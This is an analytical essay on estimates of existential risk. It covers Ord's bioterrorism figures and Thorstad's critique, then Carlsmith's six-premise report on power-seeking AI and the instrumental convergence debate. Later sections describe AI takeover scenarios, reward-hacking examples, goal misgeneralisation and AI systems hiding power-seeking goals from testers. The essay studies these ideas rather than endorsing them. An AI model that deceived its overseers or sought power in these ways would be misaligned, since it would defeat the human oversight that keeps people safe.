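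Ord concedes that biological weapons have killed few people historically. He suggests that the record may be too short to generalise from, and that deaths may follow a power law in which rare attacks cause most of the deaths. Thorstad answers that even the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord's view is orders of magnitude below Ord's own. He adds that states have little reason to build a doomsday pathogen as a deterrent, because they already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim at specific targets.

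The rest of Ord's case is about access. As more people become able to use a technique, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to do terrible harm. Ord ends by asking what will happen when the people able to create a global pandemic include members of a murderous cult or a rogue state. Thorstad responds that "questions are not arguments". That is a little harsh, because there is a real argument behind the question. But the argument shows only that wider access raises the risk, not how high the risk was to begin with or how far it will rise.

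Ord also describes how weakly the world governs biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had four staff and no way to check whether countries complied. Thorstad agrees with most of this but thinks it only explains why the world might fail to prevent a catastrophe once someone had the means to cause it.

In *Epistemics (Part 2)* (2023), Thorstad objects to a related suggestion, that a bigger budget for the convention would be an easy way to make the world safer. Governments tried to strengthen it from 1991 to 2001, but failed when the United States rejected the draft. Large countries worry that inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets, and smaller countries worry that inspections would become a pretext for sanctions or war. This history is a good reason to doubt that the money would buy much safety, but it doesn't justify lowering the probability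 of catastrophe. It could even justify raising it, since a treaty that nobody can strengthen will probably stay weak.

### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Ord's argument depends on someone having a motive as well as the means, and his main example is Aum Shinrikyo, which he says sought "the destruction of humanity". Millett and Snyder-Beattie go further and write that the cult wanted biological weapons expressly to cause extinction, citing a book about it by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton.

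Thorstad found something different in the same book. Lifton writes that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, expected to survive the final war with a small band of followers, who would then create the world's religious future. The cult planned communes called Lotus Villages, which were meant to save Japan and eventually humanity. One of its doctors said on the radio that the cult would preserve medical knowledge and rebuild medicine from the ground up after a third world war. Thorstad says the many doctors the cult attracted saw it as their job to help the movement survive a biological attack.

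Thorstad is right that extinction was not the aim, and JWS, a forum user who criticised other parts of his argument, gave him credit on this point. The mistake is clearest in Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who claim an intention that their own source contradicts. Ord's phrase, "the destruction of humanity", is vaguer and could be stretched to cover a plan to kill almost everyone.

Thorstad gives two reasons why the difference matters. Longtermists themselves insist that killing nearly everyone is far less bad than killing everyone, because the survivors can rebuild. Killing everyone except your own group is also harder than killing everyone, because any island, bunker or vaccine that protected the group would probably protect other people too.

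The second reason is weaker than he suggests. A cult that expected to survive might still release something it could not control and kill its own members along with everyone else. An existential catastrophe also does not require extinction. If Asahara's followers had survived but never managed to rebuild civilization, the result would still have been existential. Aum Shinrikyo therefore remains evidence that a group with money and trained scientists can want mass death. Its failed attempt to make a weapon from anthrax is also evidence about how competent such groups are.

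Thorstad complains that effective altruists always bring up Aum Shinrikyo. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name two other groups, both environmentalist, one that openly called for human extinction and one that wanted to destroy most of humanity. But they add that no such group has yet been capable of a catastrophic attack. Thorstad had asked for a group that wanted to cause extinction and had the technology, money and organisation to do it, and nobody in the exchange named one. Eevee (2023), who shared the Aum Shinrikyo post on the forum, thought it showed that effective altruists need stronger arguments about existential risk.

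### Steven Byrnes on natural pandemics and the future

Byrnes objected to Thorstad's 10,000 re-runs of COVID-19 by asking how many natural pandemics would kill more than half, or even nine-tenths, of the people they infect, and what would happen then. Grilo took Thorstad to mean only that Ord had not addressed such cases.

The XPT allows a rough test of Ord's 1 in 10,000 against the whole class of natural pandemics. Its teams usually put the historical chance that a pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at about 0.3 percent a year, or about once every three centuries. COVID-19 was not that deadly. For Ord's figure to be right, roughly 1 in 3,000 pandemics that deadly would have to be an existential catastrophe. That share is not obviously too high, and the claim is much less absurd than the one about COVID-19.

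The tournament's forecasts for extinction fall on either side of this. Participants with expertise in biological risk gave a median of 0.01 percent for extinction from natural pathogens by 2100, the same as Ord's 1 in 10,000. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.0018 percent, or about 1 in 55,000. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Byrnes is therefore right about the reference class. This makes Ord's number defensible although, as Thorstad complains, Ord never defended it.

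Byrnes's further objection matters more for Ord's 1 in 30 estimate. Because the estimate covers about a century, he argued, the relevant do-it-yourself biology is that of 2085, not 2023. Nobody has observed the biology of 2085, so researchers' failure to find empirical support for the danger proves little. He said the same about the Soviet programme, which had 1985 technology at best.

Grilo, who generally sides with Thorstad on this subject, conceded the point but thought data could still help. For example, one could measure how laboratory accidents have changed as the cost of reading DNA fell, and extrapolate. He also pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will improve along with the technology for attack. He expected the risk to rise overall, but still found Ord's figure ad hoc and opaque.

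Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the danger from terrorism at about 1 in 7,000 per century, so technology would have to increase it 240-fold to reach 1 in 30. If the corrected figure of 1 in 300,000 is better, the increase would have to be 10,000-fold. Ord has said in an interview that the number of people with access could become thousands or millions of times larger, so both increases are possible. But most people who gain access to a technique will be bad at it, and defences will improve too. Ord would have to argue that the danger grows almost as fast as the number of users, and he doesn't do so in his chapter.

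### How many experts are sceptical?

When one reader complained that Thorstad never justified calling 1 in 30 extremely high, Thorstad pointed to Parts 9 to 11, from which he concludes that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's estimate. Another reader, ClimateDoc, looked up the evidence in Part 10 and found two papers with seven authors between them and a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors, a total of at most eleven people.

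Thorstad replied to Peeter Laas that he considered the claim uncontroversial, and asked him to say so publicly. Laas, a commenter with a doctorate in gene technology who had spent 13 years on the biological advisory board of an EU member state, had already written that he could not see the risk getting anywhere near 1 percent unless people spread dangerous agents and laboratories unnecessarily. He argued that an attack would stay regional without a large and sophisticated system for releasing the pathogen. Jeff Kaufman answered that a contagious disease spreads by itself, so the first release can be small. This is a fair reply to the point about delivery, but it leaves open whether anyone could make such a disease.

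JWS then objected that Thorstad had not said how many experts there are or how many agree with him, which JWS found odd from someone who often accuses effective altruists of overconfidence. JWS also said that Part 11 used the XPT selectively. It reported that superforecasters had lowered their median for extinction from engineered pathogens from 0.1 to 0.01 percent during the tournament, but not that the biological experts had raised theirs from 0.7 to 1 percent. If JWS is right, Thorstad used evidence selectively, as he accuses Ord of doing with the Soviet programme.

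The expert figure also warrants some caution. Fourteen biological experts answered before the tournament and only seven afterwards, so the rise in the estimate may reflect who stayed. Eight of the fourteen were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42 percent of all the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Williams warns against treating the group as representative.

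*Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* (Melin 2021) also describes a split between scholars who see a significant risk of bioterrorism from synthetic biology and others who think that people have motives for exaggerating it. Melin thinks that some estimates may be overstated but that some of the risks, including the spread of known viruses, deserve to be taken seriously.

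So ClimateDoc and JWS are right. Thorstad has shown that some specialists are sceptical but not that most are, though he may be right about that. The experts in the tournament put the risk at 1 percent, which is about a third of Ord's figure and at the bottom of the range that Thorstad attacks, so they were hardly deeply sceptical. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 percent was more than 300 times lower than Ord's, but they are not experts in biology, and nobody knows whether their skill at short-term questions extends to forecasts for the year 2100.

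The two groups disagreed most about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For an engineered pathogen that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the experts gave a median of 3 percent and the superforecasters 0.8 percent, less than a fourfold difference. Their medians for extinction differed by a factor of a hundred. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median is crude, but it suggests that the experts thought about a third of such catastrophes would lead to extinction, and the superforecasters about 1 in 80. The organisers did not ask for written reasons on these questions, for fear of spreading dangerous information, so readers cannot find out why the groups differed.

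### Language models and biology

In 2024 Thorstad added two posts on the claim that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, make biological attacks more likely. Early that year the research organisation RAND had published a study that found no effect of then-current LLMs on the viability of attack plans. A post about the study has the highest score in the EA Forum's *Biorisk skepticism* list, well above the score for Part 13, so effective altruists were paying attention to evidence on Thorstad's side.

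At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues' *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research and found it young, often speculative and limited in its methods. It concluded that existing LLMs and specialised biological AI tools posed no immediate risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* likewise reports that the most alarming warnings rest on limited evidence and that well-informed people still disagree.

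Forecasters have been more worried about how AI could change the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The participants didn't expect AI to do this until 2030, but the institute reported in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that OpenAI's o3 model already could. The forecasters had underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason not to take much reassurance from older studies.

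Doing well on a test is different from helping a beginner in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people a set of laboratory tasks and let some use LLMs from mid-2025 while the others had only the internet. In the LLM group, 5.2 percent (about four people) finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the other group. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The LLM group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

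Newer models are more capable than those in the trial. In its September 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and safety of Claude Opus 5.5, the AI company Anthropic treats the model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it has not reached the threshold for novel ones. The second threshold is more relevant to Ord's estimate, which mostly reflects worry about diseases worse than any that exist.

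None of this measures existential risk. The trial measured whether beginners could complete laboratory tasks, and Anthropic's thresholds concern what help a model can give. Neither shows how many people want to kill everyone, whether a disease would get past the public health response, or whether survivors could rebuild. The forecasting study comes closest because its forecasts concern deaths, but 100,000 deaths is about 1 in 80,000 of the world's population. If AI also multiplied existential risk by five, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's uncorrected terrorism estimate would rise from about 1 in 7,000 per century to about 1 in 1,400, and Ord's figure would still be nearly fifty times as high. There is no particular reason to expect the same multiple, since AI might help far more with small attacks than with the rare ones that could kill billions, or the other way round.

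## How the power-seeking AI report reaches its probability

Thorstad could not find the step in Ord's chapter that leads to 1 in 30. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is easier to examine because Carlsmith writes out each step and assigns it a probability. He estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can no longer control. He says he cares less about the particular number than about helping people disagree productively.

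Carlsmith leaves out other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, such as people misusing it. In his view, a system that doesn't seek power can only do as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist people who try to stop it. In a 2022 talk to Harvard's effective altruism group, he compared this with a nuclear meltdown, in which contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up.

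### The systems and the six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents fairly accurately what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

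AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, since it has no model of anything beyond the board. A system that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it does so to achieve some objective. Carlsmith needs both planning and strategic awareness because his argument depends on instrumental convergence. A system can pursue power as a means to something else only if it makes plans and understands what power would do for it.

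| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines: by 2070 it is possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
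| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimates each figure on the assumption that all the premises above it are true. The 40 percent for alignment difficulty, for example, is the probability if people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. He can therefore multiply the figures without assuming that the premises are independent.

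He gives little argument for the 65 percent on timelines, relying instead on other research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, which is erratic. In a 2017 survey, the median expert gave at least a 30 or 50 percent chance, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the figures were 3 or 10 percent.

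He expects there to be incentives to build AI with planning and strategic awareness, because these abilities would be useful for much of the work people want from AI. The remaining 20 percent is for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do that work instead.

Most of Carlsmith's discussion concerns alignment, the problem of building systems whose goals and behaviour are what people intended. One difficulty is that developers have to train on a stand-in for what they want. If they reward a system whenever people approve of its behaviour, the system may learn to manipulate people into approving. Another is that selecting for good behaviour does not determine what a system is trying to do. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, for example, but humans invented condoms to prevent pregnancy. Carlsmith nevertheless keeps his estimate below 50 percent, because strong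 training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and because testing should expose many problems unless the system deceives its testers.

The threshold of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give people some warning before one that costly, but doubts that every developer would respond responsibly. He thinks humanity would more likely than not keep or regain control even after a trillion-dollar failure. People have held back from technologies before, as with human cloning. He says he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

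Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the result. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. His central estimate varies between about 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and when he assigns low and high probabilities to every premise, the result ranges from about 1 to 40 percent. He also notes that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for worrying about AI.

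### The move above 10 percent

In the May 2022 note that raised his estimate, Carlsmith gave no reason and left the six figures as they were.

Even if AI progress had made him certain about both timelines and incentives, his estimate would still have been just short of 10 percent, because his other four figures multiply to 9.9 percent. He must therefore also have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises, or given more weight to catastrophes outside the argument. Raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40 to 57 percent each would have been enough.

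A 2023 essay by Carlsmith may provide part of the explanation. He writes that he now puts less weight on his gut feeling, which had been more sceptical than his explicit reasoning. He had expected language models to improve quickly but was still surprised when he tried the new ones, and he concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected things he already knew. This correction would justify a higher probability, but it is not new evidence about alignment or disempowerment, and the essay came a year after the revision.

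The size of the jump is not suspicious in itself, since someone can reasonably think there is up to a 50 percent chance that their credence will later double. As Carlsmith explains in the essay, they should not think the chance is higher than that. Someone at 5 percent who thought they would probably end up at 10 should already be above 5.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the draft and published twelve of them, with a spreadsheet of the reviewers' probabilities. The reviewers included Thorstad, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. Soares answered a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, so the table has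 only three figures for him.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
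| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad's total is about 1 in 5 million, and Soares's is more than three million times as high. The median total across all twelve reviewers is just under 3 percent.

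Small disagreements about individual steps can produce a large disagreement about the final probability. Aschenbrenner gives the same figures as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but his final probability is ten times lower. This is because he thinks APS systems are 2.6 times less likely to be feasible by 2070, and he roughly halves the figures for disempowerment and catastrophe.

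Thorstad's total is about 233,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. His figure for alignment difficulty (whether APS systems would be hard to keep from seeking power) is 400 times lower, and his figure for disempowerment (whether they could disempower humanity permanently) is 80 times lower, which together make a factor of 32,000. On alignment difficulty, he found too little positive argument for instrumental convergence. He is more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and his own for the other four, Thorstad's total would be 0.7 percent, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

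Soares's estimates have to be compared with Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument. Carlsmith gives 65 percent for timelines, 35 percent for alignment difficulty and 20 percent for the remaining steps from deployment to existential catastrophe. Soares's figures are 1.3, 2.7 and 4.75 times as high. Their disagreement about when the systems will arrive therefore explains little of the gap between their totals. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's 20 percent for the final stage and kept his other figures, his total would fall from 77 to 16 percent.

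In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares explains why he is so pessimistic about that stage. He doubts that many systems will be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He argues that an AI that has worked out 90 percent of a design for deadly nanomachines does not get 90 percent of their effect, and that the last bit of understanding could make a system suddenly lethal. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually improve by degrees even where a threshold seems sharp. The first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of further work. If Carlsmith is right, people will have failures to learn from. Soares doubts that they would learn, because governments did not ban risky research on viruses after COVID-19.

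In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, funded by Open Philanthropy, asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. Their medians were higher than his for timelines (80 percent), incentives (90) and alignment difficulty (58), but much lower for high-impact failures (25 percent), disempowerment (5) and catastrophe (40). They put the overall risk at 1 percent. Like Thorstad, they doubted that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity, but they thought alignment would probably be hard. Carlsmith moved only a little towards their estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their accuracy on such long-range questions is unproven.

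### Does multiplying many stages push the answer down?

Soares also objects to the method, which he says commits the multi-stage fallacy. The blogger and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had described this fallacy as a way of making almost anything look improbable. If someone splits an outcome into enough steps and gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, the product will be tiny. A person who assigns 50 percent to every premise will get 12.5 percent with three premises and 1.6 percent with six, even though the outcome being estimated is the same.

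Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the mistake must be in the numbers people put in. One likely mistake is failing to update on the earlier premises. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and six things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Each has a 20 percent chance of going wrong in the competent world and an 80 percent chance in the incompetent world. Before anything has happened, each has a 50 percent chance of going wrong, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent. But the real risk is the average of 0.2^6 and 0.8^6, which is 13 percent, about eight times as much.

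Each failure is evidence that the world is incompetent, so for someone who updates correctly, the conditional probabilities should climb from 50 percent to 68, 76, 79, 80 and 80. Soares worries that people asked for the fifth probability answer as if they had learned little from the first four failures.

Carlsmith anticipated this objection in the report. He answers that an argument with few premises can hide how much has to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. In his exchange with Soares, he gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He also offers the three-premise version as a check, and it again comes to about 5 percent, but this is not independent confirmation because he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions.

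The superforecasters' answers are somewhat better evidence. Their six medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the overall risk they gave. This gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the median of several people's totals does not have to equal the product of their medians. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6 percent chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200, which multiply to 2.4 percent. The longer period explains some of the difference, but having fewer steps may explain some too.

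To show that Carlsmith's 5 percent is too low for this reason, a critic would have to say which conditional figure is too low and what common cause links it to the earlier premises. Soares does this in part when he says that civilization would respond incompetently. If so, a world that has deployed dangerous systems will probably also fail to correct them, and 40 percent for disempowerment may be too low. Carlsmith accepts that the quality of the world's response could link his premises, but he sees no reason to think it is closely related to how hard alignment is technically. That seems right, and it limits how much the correction can raise the estimate. For six equally likely premises to yield 77 percent, each would need a probability of about 96 percent.

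A separate complaint is that the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as people deploying a dangerous system by accident. Kokotajlo appears to give a lot of weight to this or to the bias against long arguments, since his six figures multiply to 44 percent but he gives a total of 65 percent. Carlsmith replies that nearly any story of AI takeover includes enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so few routes can avoid those premises. He finds it more plausible that people could deploy misaligned systems without strong incentives, or mishandle an easy alignment problem, but he doesn't think such cases make up anywhere near half of the risk. If they did make up half, his original total would double to about 10 percent. Missing routes could therefore explain a revision like Carlsmith's, but hardly the gap between him and Soares.

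Soares also wants people to try the opposite breakdown, listing what humanity needs to survive. In Carlsmith's argument, humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of six premises is false. If survival instead requires three things, each with a 50 percent chance, humanity survives only 12.5 percent of the time, so the same noncommittal answers give an 87.5 percent risk. Carlsmith finds the exercise useful but replies that survival doesn't strictly require everything on Soares's list. Humanity might, for instance, survive even if advanced AI arrives within 20 years. Carlsmith's reply is stronger, because a catastrophe does require most of his premises, but Soares hasn't shown that survival requires all of his conditions.

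### Moderate answers to vague questions

The same arithmetic can also make a risk look too high. If a cautious person gives every premise a probability between 40 and 80 percent, a six-premise argument can only produce a total between 0.4 and 26 percent, whatever the evidence. Even 0.4 percent, which is small for ordinary purposes, is enormous to a longtermist who thinks 10^30 lives are at stake. A person who knows nothing about AI and gives each premise 50 percent gets a 1.6 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

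Vague premises make this more likely, because people who are unsure what a question means tend to stay near the middle. Carlsmith himself says his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel found it hard to give a probability for the permanent disempowerment of humanity because he didn't know which outcomes would count. He asks, for example, whether a world run by emulated human minds would. Carlsmith replies that it depends partly on whether the emulations are human and how intentional the change was. He also raises a case that he grants is on the edge of his definition, in which the emulations take over through voluntary trade although most people would not have wanted this on reflection.

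Open Philanthropy instructed reviewers that even rough probabilities were better than words like "plausible". That is reasonable if the aim is to find out where people disagree, and the spreadsheet shows this well, but multiplying rough probabilities together doesn't measure the risk.

Alex Bates makes a related objection in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker. Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 percent, but argues that an average is misleading when the probabilities behind it are uncertain by orders of magnitude. A few very high values can dominate the average. The mean of the estimates by Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, is about 17 percent, roughly six times the median. Bates thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

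But someone deciding what to do still needs the average. If you think there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is 50 percent and a 90 percent chance that it is 0.5 percent, the risk is probably tiny, but your overall credence in a catastrophe should be about 5.5 percent. Bates's point affects how people should describe their uncertainty more than how much they should spend on the problem.

The worry about moderate numbers doesn't show that 5 percent is too high, any more than the multi-stage fallacy shows that it is too low. A sceptic has to show that at least one premise deserves a very low probability. One is enough because the total can't be higher than the probability of the least likely premise. Replacing Carlsmith's 40 percent for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1 percent, and changing nothing else, would lower the total to about 1 in 7,800.

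Thorstad's estimate of 0.1 percent needs a strong defence. If he thought there was even a 1 percent chance that Carlsmith's 40 percent was right, his own estimate could not be below 0.4 percent. To stay at 0.1 percent, he can allow Carlsmith at most a 1 in 400 chance of being right. Finding the argument for instrumental convergence incomplete would not by itself justify that much confidence. He would need positive reasons to think that building APS systems that don't seek power will be easy.

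## Does usefulness of power imply that AI systems will seize it?

Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1 percent because he thought Carlsmith had argued for the wrong claim. Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems to seek enough power to disempower humanity. In Parts 6 to 8 of his series, Thorstad objected that the report mostly shows that power would be useful to them. He wrote in 2023 that power would be useful to almost anything with goals, including toddlers and toads, but it doesn't follow that a toad is disposed to take it from us.

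He developed the objection in a GPI working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and most fully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). Both papers also discuss mathematical theorems about power-seeking, but the informal argument predates them and has persuaded more people.

### Three claims about power

Thorstad starts from a definition by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some instrumental values are convergent, by which he meant that an agent who attained them would be more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds for many different goals and situations. He took this to imply that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

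Thorstad separates the two halves of this definition and adds a stronger claim, which he says the argument for existential risk needs.

| Claim | About AI systems | A parallel claim about people and money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal Realization | Power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents would probably seek power | Most people try to earn money |
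| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own | Most people would take everyone else's money for good |

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Goal Realization is about what would promote a single goal, while Goal Pursuit is about a whole agent, who usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one.

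The example also shows why the amount of power matters. Thorstad pursues money, in that he hopes his employer will pay him every month, but few people would rob a bank for it. Hardly anyone wants total and permanent control over humanity, and he thinks most people would find it unappealing even if they could have it.

Thorstad supposes that he could get away with the robbery, which sets aside the fear of prison. An agent might refrain from taking something useful because taking it would require too much time, effort or risk, or because it would conflict with something else the agent values, such as scruples about theft. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example of the first reason. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. A very capable AI could get power more easily,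 so it would have less reason of this kind to hold back. But scruples don't have to weaken as ability grows, so Thorstad's objection still applies to superhuman systems, provided that they have scruples.

People disagree about whether AI systems will seize power. Thorstad is clearly right that Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, as the bank robbery example shows. But the example doesn't show that an AI will have anything like his concern for other people. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that current methods could give a superintelligence an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape. It attributes the danger to indifference to people, not malice. An indifferent agent would have no scruples about seizing power, so it would hold back only if doing so hindered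 its goals more than it helped them.

The argument also may not need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in full. Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures requires only that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways. Suppose companies deploy 1,000 different systems, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of seeking catastrophic power. The chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. Thorstad could answer that the attempt would fail because people and the other 999 systems would oppose it. That is a good reply, but it does not show that no system would try.

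Still, if nearly all capable agents sought power, we could expect a future system to do so without knowing much about it. Without the claim about a wide range of agents, the case depends on what developers build and how they train it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to support this conclusion. Gallow finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would have certain biases, such as towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. But as Thorstad reads him, inferring a dangerous kind of power-seeking from these biases requires more substantive assumptions about what the agents want.

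### The argument from misalignment

The most common informal defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit tries to supply those assumptions. Thorstad calls it the argument from misalignment and finds versions of it in Carlsmith's report and in papers by Leonard Dung and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. It has two premises:

- Misaligned Deployment: humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
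- Misaligned Disempowerment: misaligned agents would probably pursue certain values, such as power, so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Together these imply that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad's reply depends on what "misaligned" means. The papers he discusses define it slightly differently, but all use it for goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. By that standard, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. Developers will very likely deploy systems with flaws this small, so the first premise is easy to accept. But the second premise is then false, because caring slightly too much about green tea gives an AI no reason to seize power.

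Thorstad suggests two stronger meanings that would make the second premise plausible. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent minds some kinds of human disempowerment far less than it should. It might, for example, see nothing wrong with removing humans from power. In rapid swamping, an agent cares about some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. Such an agent might dislike removing humans from power but accept it for enough green tea. Either meaning makes the first premise a much bolder prediction, which needs evidence that developers will deploy agents like these.

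One reason to expect AI systems to have unintended goals is reward mis-specification, which arises because developers have to train on a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same mistake on a larger scale. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living human, because this is the fastest way to run trials.

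Another reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that works well in training but differs from the intended one in other settings. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, which learned to harvest trees where there were many, kept chopping as fast as it could in new surroundings until it had destroyed the forest.

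Developers might also fail to notice such goals. It is still hard to identify a large AI system's goals by examining its internal workings, and a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would have good reason not to reveal it.

Thorstad accepts that all of this can happen to some degree, but doubts that it will scale up to underweighting or swamping. Most of the examples involve very simple systems, which had no information about what their designers wanted beyond the reward. Language models understand instructions and ordinary morality much better, and he cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that this makes catastrophe less likely. He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems train in a wider range of situations, much as it does in humans. No known example comes close to the degree of misgeneralisation that Catastrophic Goal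 Pursuit requires.

This is a reasonable answer to the examples as they stand, since a program that put a bucket over its head is weak evidence about a superintelligence. But the argument about wider training has an important gap, because developers cannot rehearse the situation that matters most, in which a system has a real opportunity to take over the world. A commenter on Carlsmith's later work describes the usual worry as whether people will get alignment right the first time they build an AI that is both motivated to attempt a takeover and likely to succeed. A system's behavior in many other situations is evidence about what it would do with that opportunity only if it treats the situations as alike, and a deceptive system would not.

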